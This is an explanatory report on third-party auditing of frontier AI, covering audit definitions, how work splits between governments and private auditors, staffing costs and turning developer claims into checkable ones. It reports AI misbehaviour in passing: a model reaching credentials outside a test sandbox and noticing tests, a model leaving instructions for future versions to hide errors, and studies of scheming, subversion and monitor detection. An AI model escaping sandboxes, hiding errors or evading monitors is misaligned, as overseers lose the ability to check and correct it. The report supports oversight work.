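# Third-party audits of AI systems: checking developers' claims without a large government technical staff

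## What a third-party audit is and why governments want them

A third-party audit of an AI system is a systematic, evidence-based check by an organisation independent of both the developer and its customers. It examines the developer's claims about the system or how the developer works. Accountants do similar work on company finances, as do testing laboratories on consumer products, but the practice is new in AI. Governments want these audits mostly because private auditors could do technical work that public agencies don't have the staff to do.

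In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a safety assessment of a model called Claude Fable 5.1. The company rated the risk from automated AI research as low because the model remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". It matters whether this is true, because a model that could do those people's jobs could speed up the building of its own successors, perhaps faster than anyone could test them. This raises the question of who could check the claim.

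Anthropic's own staff are best placed to judge the model's research ability, because they have the model, colleagues to compare it with and records of what it has contributed to their work. But they also have a conflict of interest, since their employer sells the model. A customer can set the model research problems but cannot see how Anthropic's engineers do on the same ones. A government official could ask for the records, if the law allowed it, but would then have to interpret them. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, ran its own tests, and Anthropic reports that the findings were consistent with the company's view. Those findings offer some support for that view, but how much depends on what METR could see and what it had to take on trust.

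### Who does the checking

Standards bodies classify assessments by the assessor's interest in what is being assessed. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for testing and certification in any industry, defines a first-party assessment as one done by the provider, such as Anthropic's tests of its own model. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a bank that tries the model before signing a contract. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

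Under the ISO/IEC definition, a check by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts for the developer and under its control. Investors also count as first parties, while regulators who enforce consumer-protection law count as second parties because they represent users. AI researchers use these terms more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the leading developers, gives pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as examples of third-party assessment, though both are government bodies.

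A developer assessing its own system has the best access to evidence but the worst incentives. Brundage and colleagues describe developers competing on capability and market position while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release, with safety teams that can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Customers have good reason to assess a system honestly, but they usually see only the product, and an independent assessor without special access is in much the same position. Third-party audits are meant to give an insider's evidence to someone who doesn't share the developer's interests, which requires the auditor to be independent and the developer to grant access.

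### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field often use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. They define verification more narrowly, as establishing whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic process that may draw on both, and it ends in a conclusion on whether the developer's information is accurate or whether the developer meets a standard.

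Much of the outside work on AI models so far is evaluation. In autumn 2026, for example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra for abilities that someone could misuse in biology. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team got access on 26 October and found that an early variant, with the separate filters around the model switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's public release.

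SecureBio measured how the model behaved, which was useful and changed the product. An auditor would instead have started from a claim, for example that the model OpenAI sells refuses such requests even when the outer filters fail, or from a rule that requires this, and then concluded whether the evidence supports it. That conclusion requires more than test scores. Someone also has to establish, for instance, that the variant tested is the one customers later receive.

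ISO/IEC use "verification" only for claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained. For claims about a future use, they use the weaker term "validation", which means confirming that the claim is plausible. An auditor can verify that a model failed a certain set of research tasks in September, but can at most find it plausible that the same model will do no harm in a hospital next year, however good the evidence.

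### Three parties and a criterion

In accounting, an audit has three parties. *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists them as a responsible party, who answers for the information; a practitioner, who gives a conclusion on it; and the intended users of the report. In AI, these are the developer, the auditor and whoever relies on the result, such as a regulator, an insurer, a government department choosing a supplier or the general public.

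At least one of the users has to be someone other than the responsible party. A company can meet this condition internally, because ICAEW accepts its board as the user when its managers are responsible for the operations being audited. An AI developer could therefore commission a proper audit and keep the report within the company. A regulator would learn nothing from such an audit, even if the developer's directors learned a lot.

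The three parties share a criterion, the stated standard against which the auditor judges the evidence. It may come from law, industry practice or the developer's own safety framework, which is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached. ICAEW ask that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and under the ISO/IEC definition someone has to set the requirements before the audit begins. To test Anthropic's phrase "well below", for example, an auditor would need a list of research tasks, a group of human researchers for comparison and a margin that counts as "well". If these weren't set in advance, two auditors could use different task lists and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

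### Secret evidence and scarce specialists

Developers often have good reasons not to publish the evidence for their claims, even though that would be the simplest way to address doubts. The evidence may contain trade secrets or customers' data. Some of it is also dangerous, so developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues expect the unpublished part to grow, partly because companies may keep their riskiest systems for internal use, where the public can't try them.

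But a developer with something to hide can give the same reasons. With an audit, the developer shows the evidence to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor publishes a conclusion that outsiders can rely on without seeing the evidence themselves. Practice was still far from this at the end of 2025, when most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues.

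A regulator with full legal access to a developer's training records, test transcripts and security logs would still need specialists to interpret them. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep such people and to keep up with the technology, and that private auditors can pay more and grow faster. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that rules prescribing every technical safeguard may go out of date as the technology changes, whereas an independent assessor can adapt.

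The main reason for governments to use third-party audits is that they lack technical experts, but the evidence for this shortage is limited. Brundage and colleagues support the claim with general reasoning and give no staffing figures. Several of them work at organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so some of the people making the argument might do the audits. Their examples also show that the shortage is not total, since the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Handing the work to private firms does not create new specialists, though these firms may be better at finding them. Brundage and colleagues list growing audit providers quickly without losing quality among the unsolved problems.

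Governments also want third-party audits for reasons other than staffing. They buy AI systems, and one credible audit could spare many agencies from each examining the same model. Brundage and colleagues also argue on constitutional grounds that private auditing keeps any single institution from holding all the power over AI oversight and makes politically motivated investigations less likely. They still want public authorities to set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors.

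### From verifiable claims to frontier AI auditing

The idea of third-party AI audits took shape in reaction to ethics principles. By 2019 more than 80 organisations had published principles for AI, but these were not binding, and outsiders could seldom check whether the organisations followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, called for developers to move on to claims that other people could check. It drew a comparison with flying, where passengers' trust comes from the technologies, laws and institutions that surround an aircraft maker rather than from the maker's publicity about safety.

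The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. "We tested this model for help with cyberattacks before release" meets this definition, but "We take safety seriously" does not, because it is hard to say what would show it to be false. The evidence only has to make a claim more or less likely, and mathematical proof is seldom available. The report also concedes that some important claims cannot be verified, and that checking claims would not on its own make developers behave responsibly.

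Brundage and colleagues included third-party auditing among the ten mechanisms in their 2020 report. They argued that developers have justifiable reasons for secrecy, but that these reasons also tempt them to evade scrutiny. An outside auditor with privileged, secure access could examine the private information and judge whether the developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. The auditor might be an independent body with government-backed powers to punish, several agencies within a government, or one or more private expert organisations. The report even included internal audits with published results, which are first-party work in the ISO/IEC sense. Brundage and colleagues did not settle who should pay for audits, or whether licensing auditors was feasible in so varied a field. They recommended only that a coalition of interested parties set up a task force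 to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits. They saw private audits as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it.

In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a shorter follow-up in *Science*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) described an auditor who sees restricted information and then either vouches for the developer's claims or releases the information in anonymous or aggregate form. They argued that such audits add to trust only if people trust the auditors and if a developer that fails an audit suffers for it. Auditors therefore need strong incentives to report accurately, and protection when they raise concerns. Avin and colleagues also noted that an auditor can examine only what the developer has written down, and that there were not yet any common standards for what records to keep.

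These authors mostly had in mind audits of systems with one job. The 2020 examples were self-driving cars and medical AI, which auditors could check for safety, and search engines and recommendation systems, which they could check for harmful bias. A hiring tool that ranks job applicants is also a narrow system. Because its purpose is clear, an auditor can decide in advance what to check, such as whether the tool passes over one group of applicants more often than another, then collect past rankings and compare the groups. People may still disagree about the right measure of fairness.

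Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI at or near the highest level of capability at the time, is harder to assess. One model may write software, answer medical questions and help with chemistry, and people understand its newest abilities least. A model can also cause harm without being released, if thieves copy it or if it misbehaves while the developer's staff are using it. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed in 2026 that audits cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make decisions about safety. They want auditors to check for deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They compared this list of risks with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those without very significant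 harm and those that involved no frontier system, such as incidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, which are highly capable but only at driving.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The evaluation against standards is included because a company could otherwise pass by claiming very little. For example, an auditor could confirm a company's statement that it thought about safety before release without anyone learning anything useful. How thoroughly the auditor checks is a separate choice, and the proposal includes a four-level scale of assurance for it. They judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist in December 2025.

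Narrow and frontier audits overlap in practice because companies build narrow products on frontier models. An employer's hiring tool, for example, may be a thin layer of software over a large developer's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a tool is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

In September 2026, California enacted laws on who may audit AI systems. OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). That same month, the White House and six leading companies signed a voluntary accord in favour of outside auditors. By 6 December, the six companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

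## Dividing the work between government and private auditors

The six companies' agreement to hire auditors settles who will run the tests, but testing is only one of at least seven jobs in an audit regime. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and turn that decision into criteria. An authority has to accredit the auditors, which means formally recognizing them as competent and independent. After the tests, the auditors or someone else must judge the results. Someone also has to enforce the consequences and oversee the auditors. A government short of technical staff will want to hand over as many of these jobs as it safely can.

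### Jobs that can leave government

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is the hardest task for government to hand to private auditors. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that this is a choice about values, so it should rest with people who answer to the public. Their example is ISO/IEC's 2021 technical report on bias in AI, which lists statistical measures of bias. An auditor can use those measures to calculate how often a hiring tool rejects women, but a legislature, regulator or court has to decide what counts as discrimination.

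Government and private experts can more easily share the work of setting criteria. China's government sets broad duties for chatbots, and its standards agency has turned them into numerical thresholds. According to Hadfield and Clark, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Any competent tester could apply this rule. But allowing a model to answer one in twenty of the questions it should refuse is a decision about acceptable risk, so a public authority should approve such rules, though private experts can draft them.

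Testing takes the most labour and is the easiest job to hand to private auditors, at least when the method is standard. They can also judge the results if the criteria leave little to discretion. A private body can handle accreditation too, provided that someone can hold that body to account.

Governments can hand over only part of enforcement to private bodies. An auditor can refuse to certify a developer, and a private regulator could fine a client under a contract, but only the state can compel a company that refuses to cooperate. Private bodies can also do some of the work of supervising auditors, but a public authority has to have final oversight. Otherwise nobody answerable to the public would know whether the auditors were doing their work.

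### Governments that do the testing themselves

Mint's *AI oversight* puts the annual budget of the UK AI Security Institute at about £66 million and calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The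 funding ratios probably differ because of a $10 million loan spread over two years, which IFP, a Washington think tank, counts as raising the American budget to $15 million in fiscal 2026. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the centre spent nothing on computing.

Even so, CAISI reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which ordinary customers don't get. But Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on several 2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

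At a House hearing, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the centre could use more money, partly to compete with private employers for testers. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill under discussion would give the centre $20 million a year, though its sponsor thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. IFP estimated that the centre would need $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million.

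Government testers don't need developers' money, but they depend on politicians. The American centre's director lasted only days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Companies and other agencies also have no legal duty to act on the centre's findings, and more money would not fix this or the centre's dependence on politicians.

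### Regulatory markets

A government could instead require developers to buy oversight from private firms that it licenses. Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, circulated this idea in 2019 and returned to it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their model, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. Each developer must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch later. The regulator then writes detailed requirements, checks compliance and may impose penalties.

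The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on leniency, because one that fails to achieve the outcome the government set can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will draw investors and engineers into building better oversight tools, which they think public agencies are badly placed to build.

The 2026 version of the proposal gives an example in which the government wants to reduce the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make biological weapons. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group then assesses license applicants against the general principle that their work "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to attempts to extract help making such weapons. The group decides what counts as high confidence and revises its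 view as testing methods improve.

Oversight is harder in this example than with self-driving cars. A government can compare car crashes among the clients of different private regulators, but it can't wait for biological attacks to happen and then count them. The expert group has to judge the quality of the tests, so it needs people who understand them. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical experts, though perhaps fewer.

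Hadfield and Clark also suggest that a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That would greatly reduce the government's work in a field such as hiring software. But if only six frontier developers need auditing, overseeing five private regulators would reduce its work much only if supervising a regulator took less work than testing a developer. Hadfield and Clark add that competition between regulators may fail where only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, because there would be too few clients to support several regulators.

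The case for private regulators is stronger in small countries. A private regulator could hold licences from several governments, each with its own required outcomes, and a poorer country could use oversight that richer ones have already paid for. Markets for private regulation would still need other public systems to support them. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses these markets alongside registers of frontier models and autonomous AI agents. With a register of models, a government would at least know which developers have to buy oversight.

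### Independent verification organisations

Fathom, an American policy non-profit, has proposed a closely related design in which a government licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI systems. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a separation between the company that builds a system, the organisation that tests it and the government that sets the standard. An IVO would examine the models with its own tools rather than only confirm that the developer had followed its stated procedures.

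Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, which it lists as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Developers could opt in to verification for other harms to people and property, and in return would get a mark of trust, clearer legal liability and easier access to insurance. Fathom thinks competition between IVOs suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory part, but leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many.

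The plans differ over which jobs the government keeps. According to Fathom's comparison, OpenAI's plan would let developers choose their own auditors, and the government centre would set only the audit method. Anthropic's plan would have the centre set the safety outcomes and would let government block a dangerous model. Fathom prefers public control over outcomes, because a rule about method covers how to measure danger but not how much danger is acceptable. Fathom is not a neutral judge, since it also helped draft federal legislation on IVOs.

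Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, argues that both this design and regulatory markets would reward the wrong qualities. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he predicts that competing IVOs would meet the government's minimum as quickly and cheaply as they could, like credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from picking a lenient one, but it would also remove the commercial reason to develop better methods. Scholl's objection matters most where the government's standard is vague. If the standard is precise and somebody checks the auditors' work, a cheap audit that meets it may be good enough.

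In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, accept that private governance is not enough on its own because there are some things only government can do.

### A mixed model

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to tell which audits might suit private firms. They studied nine audit regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, medical devices and telecommunications. For each audit, they recorded who developed the method, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

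Public bodies did more of the auditing work where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, and the audit exposed sensitive information. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". In aviation, where criticality is high, public bodies take a large part at every stage. For radio devices, where it is low, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the public body judges only the auditors. Public involvement was also higher where a few companies dominated the market, perhaps because a government can examine a handful of firms itself but not thousands of products.

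Their decision logic has three steps:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, it needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them. Many routine audits with little sensitive information favour private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match those needs.

For AI, Stein and colleagues would therefore have public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests need access to a model's internals. One example is testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon, since the results might themselves help an attacker. Private auditors, under public oversight, could check a company's risk-management procedures, most of its security and its scores on standard tests. Public bodies could also bring in outside specialists for particular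 jobs, so civil servants would not have to do all the public testing themselves.

The study describes how regimes divide the work but doesn't show which division works best. Aviation regulators may be closely involved because flying is dangerous, but the study doesn't show that their involvement makes flying safer. Hadfield and Clark cite underfunded oversight of Boeing as a warning.

Stein and colleagues also estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of public staff if AI remains highly critical and concentrated in a few companies. They scaled other regulators' staff to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from aviation gave 600 to 900 people, and scaling from medical devices gave 100 to 200. Nuclear cybersecurity, which actually has about 40 staff, gave 1,250 to 2,000. The range is so wide that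 the estimate is useful only as a sign that a few dozen people may not be enough. Stein and colleagues call it a rough first approximation and note that the number of audits an industry needs is not necessarily proportional to its revenue.

### Private auditors and the supply of experts

Brundage and colleagues' 2026 proposal moves more of the technical work, and even part of the supervision, out of government. Private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, would carry out the audits. A separate non-profit would oversee them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Under the proposal, government would have the final say over this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could hire and adapt like a private organisation while drawing its authority from the state.

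The weak point is still the supply of specialists. When one leaves government for an audit firm, the government has one fewer official able to check that firm's work. AI developers, auditors and government recruit from much the same small pool, as Paul Christiano's career illustrates. He worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which METR grew, and then became head of AI safety at the American government's testing centre.

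The pool of people working on oversight can grow, however, if auditors recruit from AI developers, which employ thousands of people. Recruiting mainly from government would only move the shortage. Hadfield and Clark expect a market to draw engineers away from developers by giving them a way to leave and start companies that regulate developers.

The evaluators are small but growing. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced $40 million in funding in August. Accenture, a much larger consulting firm, was entering the field through its AI business, Faculty, whose employees Anthropic planned to embed.

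METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. METR's *Updates* (2026) reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The new commitments are about seven times the American testing centre's annual appropriation, though donors may pay them over several years. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models, which would otherwise be a substantial cost.

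A small evaluator can assess several developers in a few months. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), between March and June 2026 METR published a risk assessment based on internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, tested an OpenAI model before release and reviewed one of Anthropic's own risk assessments. One researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. But the four-company assessment was mainly about agents acting without permission. An audit that also covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and model theft would need other specialists.

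### An illustrative staffing sum

A rough calculation shows how much public capacity private auditors might save. Suppose a country audits six frontier developers twice a year. The table lists every assumption, and those marked "illustrative" are round numbers chosen for the example.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 12 a year | Six developers, two audits each |
| Threats examined | 4 per audit | Fathom's list of catastrophic risks |
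| Auditors | 12 per threat | Upper figure from Stein and colleagues |
| Length of audit | 3 months, with no idle time between audits | Illustrative |
| Support staff | 1 for every 8 professionals | Middle of IFP's range |
| Cost of each employee | $350,000 a year | IFP's figure for technical staff in government |
| Other costs | 10% for overheads, then 18% of the new total for contractors and computing | IFP |
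| Public staff setting risk limits and approving criteria | 8 | Illustrative: 2 per threat |
| Public staff licensing and supervising auditors | 10 | Illustrative: 2 for each of 5 audit firms |
| Public staff judging disputed results and enforcing | 6 | Illustrative |
| Public back-checks | One threat re-examined in 3 of the 12 audits, with the same effort | Illustrative |

Each audit takes 48 auditors a quarter of a year, or 12 person-years, so twelve audits a year take 144 person-years. With 18 support staff, the audit firms need 162 people, more than three times METR's full-time workforce. The audits cost about $74 million a year, or $6 million each. Private firms may well have to pay more than government, and if each employee cost twice as much, the annual cost would be about $147 million.

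The government keeps 24 professionals for criteria, supervision and enforcement. It needs another nine for back-checks, in which someone repeats part of an audit to see whether the first auditor reported truthfully. With support staff, the total is 37 people and costs about $17 million a year, more than the American centre's current $10 million.

If the government did all the testing itself, it would need 178 people. Using private auditors would cut the public workforce by about four-fifths, but it would raise the total across government and the audit firms to 199, because the government would need staff to license the auditors and repeat their work. The larger total would make the country's shortage of specialists slightly worse.

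The reduction in government staff depends heavily on how thorough the audits are. Suppose instead that three auditors examine each threat for six weeks. The audit firms then need only about 20 people and $9 million a year, but the government still needs 28 people, because most of its work does not shrink with the audits. It would need 36 to do everything itself, so hiring and supervising outside auditors reduces its staff by only eight.

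The mixed model falls in between. If public testers kept responsibility for two of the four threats in the thorough version, say weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, the government would need about 118 people and the audit firms 81. This would cost the government about $54 million a year, roughly twice the American centre's requested budget for 2027 and well below the British institute's current budget.

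## Turning a developer's claim into something an auditor can check

Government staff and private auditors both need a claim precise enough to be proved false. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it said the model's safeguards were as robust as those of its predecessor, Fable 5.1. In early testing the new model blocked about 55% fewer requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The filters may have been blocking fewer harmless requests, or letting more dangerous ones through. An auditor can't use Anthropic's claim to decide between these explanations, because "as robust as" doesn't specify what to measure.

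### What a checkable claim contains

An auditor could check this claim: "From 10 to 30 November 2026, the share of dangerous biology requests blocked by the filters on the public version of Claude Fable 5.2 was no more than one percentage point below the share blocked by those on Fable 5.1, on a test set chosen in advance that includes known tricks for evading filters." The claim specifies a system and version, a measurable property (the share blocked), a threshold (one percentage point), conditions of use and a period. The auditor also needs a criterion for passing, such as a rule that safeguards must not weaken from one version to the next.

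If the claim doesn't name a version, a developer can test one model and sell another. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's assessment of its new models, that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. *CertClaim* (2026) describes a way to check from outside whether a coding service is running the model its provider claims. The method combines several kinds of evidence and accepts the claim only if a single authorised set-up explains all of them.

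A developer's claim has to be about something a tester can observe. "Scheming", which means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others, is too vague to measure. For *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research instead defined certain "covert actions" and measured how often models took them.

Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards, had no clear threshold. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the test teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this result didn't cross the company's next danger threshold, but complained that nobody could tell what number would have.

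Test conditions matter because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). In 3.1% of them, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. It also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends restricting a safety claim to the test conditions if the model behaves less safely outside them.

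Readers can't tell what a count of incidents covers unless the developer states the time period. Anthropic reported three security incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked which dates, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents.

A claim that a new model is as safe as the old one is often easier to test than an absolute claim about safety, but it can be true even if both models are dangerous. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, suggests such comparisons when nobody can quantify safety outright.

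### Six kinds of claim

The evidence an auditor needs depends on what the claim is about. Most of what developers claim about safety falls into six kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model finds 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws | The auditor repeats a sample of the tests and gets a similar score | A much lower score, or signs that the model saw the answers in training |
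| Safeguard | The filters block 95% of dangerous requests | Determined attacks on the filters customers actually get | A simple disguise that gets most requests through |
| Process | The safety team approved the model before release | Dated approvals that match staff interviews | A release date earlier than the approval |
| Security | Only 40 employees can copy the model | Access records, and a failed attempt by hired hackers to steal it | An account outside the list with permission to copy it |
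| Computing power used | No training run exceeded a stated amount of computing | Hardware inventories that match the records of jobs run | Many processors whose work nobody can account for |
| Incidents | There were three serious incidents between January and June | A search of complete logs, using an agreed definition of "serious" | A fourth incident |

An auditor can refute a claim that something never happens by finding one counterexample, but finding none supports the claim only to the extent that the auditor searched. Claims that a model cannot do something are similarly hard to confirm, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to make it succeed.

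Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, counted how many published claims an outsider could test. They found 56 claims about self-harm, violent content and bias in the safety reports for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prompting the model was enough to test only 29 of them. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or tests that outsiders couldn't repeat, so an auditor would need records or inside access to check them.

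A standard set of harmful requests covered only 17 of the 29 testable claims. Refusal was the right behaviour to look for in testing nine of those 17. Moshood and colleagues reworded the requests and found counterexamples to six of the nine. Automated graders had flagged 312 failures, but people who read the answers confirmed only 19, so an auditor who trusted the graders would have wrongly accused the developers of many failures.

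A developer can dispute even a confirmed counterexample. In discussing its results on a test of bias in question answering, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs." The researchers got the model to list ethnic slurs and counted this against the claim. Anthropic could reply that it was describing only that test. Stating the claim's conditions would have settled whether the list of slurs contradicted it.

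### Rewriting one sentence from a risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company tries to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. According to its summary, the stricter of the company's two sets of protections, called ASL-3, includes "real-time classifier guards assessed via bug bounties and other red teaming". Classifier guards are filters that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for finding ways past its defences, and red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

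The sentence would be true even if the guards covered only one model and a few outsiders had spent an afternoon attacking them. An auditor could replace it with four claims about every model under ASL-3 protections in the six months to 31 January 2026. The criterion would come from Anthropic's safety framework. The auditor would set the numbers before starting work, and those used here are illustrative.

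1. The guards checked at least 99.9% of exchanges on every route by which people could reach the models, except for accounts on a written exemption list. The auditor would list the routes and compare the number of exchanges on each with the number the guards checked.
2. Anthropic vetted the holder of every exempt account before switching off the guards. The auditor would compare the dates of the vetting records with the dates of the exemptions.
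3. The guards running on 31 January blocked at least 95% of a secret set of dangerous requests, including disguised ones. The auditor would write the requests and run the test.
4. At least 50 outsiders each spent 20 hours or more attacking the guards, and Anthropic fixed every widely usable bypass within 14 days. The auditor would check the bounty records and try the old bypasses again.

The claim about coverage would have been false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's August disclosure that the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The February report had not covered these platforms as a source of risk.

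A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so an auditor who sampled only the guards' own logs would have missed the gap. Finding it required a list of routes from another source, such as contracts with the contractors' employers. Anthropic's original sentence was true the whole time, and the guards could also have passed the blocking test because they worked properly where they ran.

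Anthropic later had an AI model search the transcripts. Company staff read 92 of them and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February risk rating from very low to low, and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

Rewriting claims this way could save government staff time. A regulator could write one set of templates for all the developers it oversees, and officials would find it easier to compare a result with a fixed threshold than to interpret a 100-page risk report. Developers could draft the claims, but someone else would have to approve them, because a developer has an incentive to choose claims it expects to pass.

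### How Apollo divided a question about subversion

Some questions are too broad for a single test. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plan, which divides the question into four claims:

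- Training did not reward models for subversion.
- Models do not attempt subversion even when skilled testers try to provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
- If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

Each claim needs different evidence. To learn what training rewarded, Apollo can read the model's reasoning during training alongside the scores it received. Apollo would need to run new experiments to try to provoke subversion, but past attempts at subversion might show up in OpenAI's records of internal use. To test detection, Apollo could plant examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the monitors catch.

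The claims also depend on one another. If monitors miss subversive reasoning, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence. If a model recognises the tests, its good behaviour in them does not show how it behaves in normal use. Because Apollo divides the question into separate claims, readers can see which part of the argument is weak, which a single verdict would hide.

The claim about internal use still needs to specify whether "use" includes training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, left instructions advising future versions to hide errors. Whether this counts against the claim depends on that definition. Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods, so its conclusions should be limited to those models and periods.

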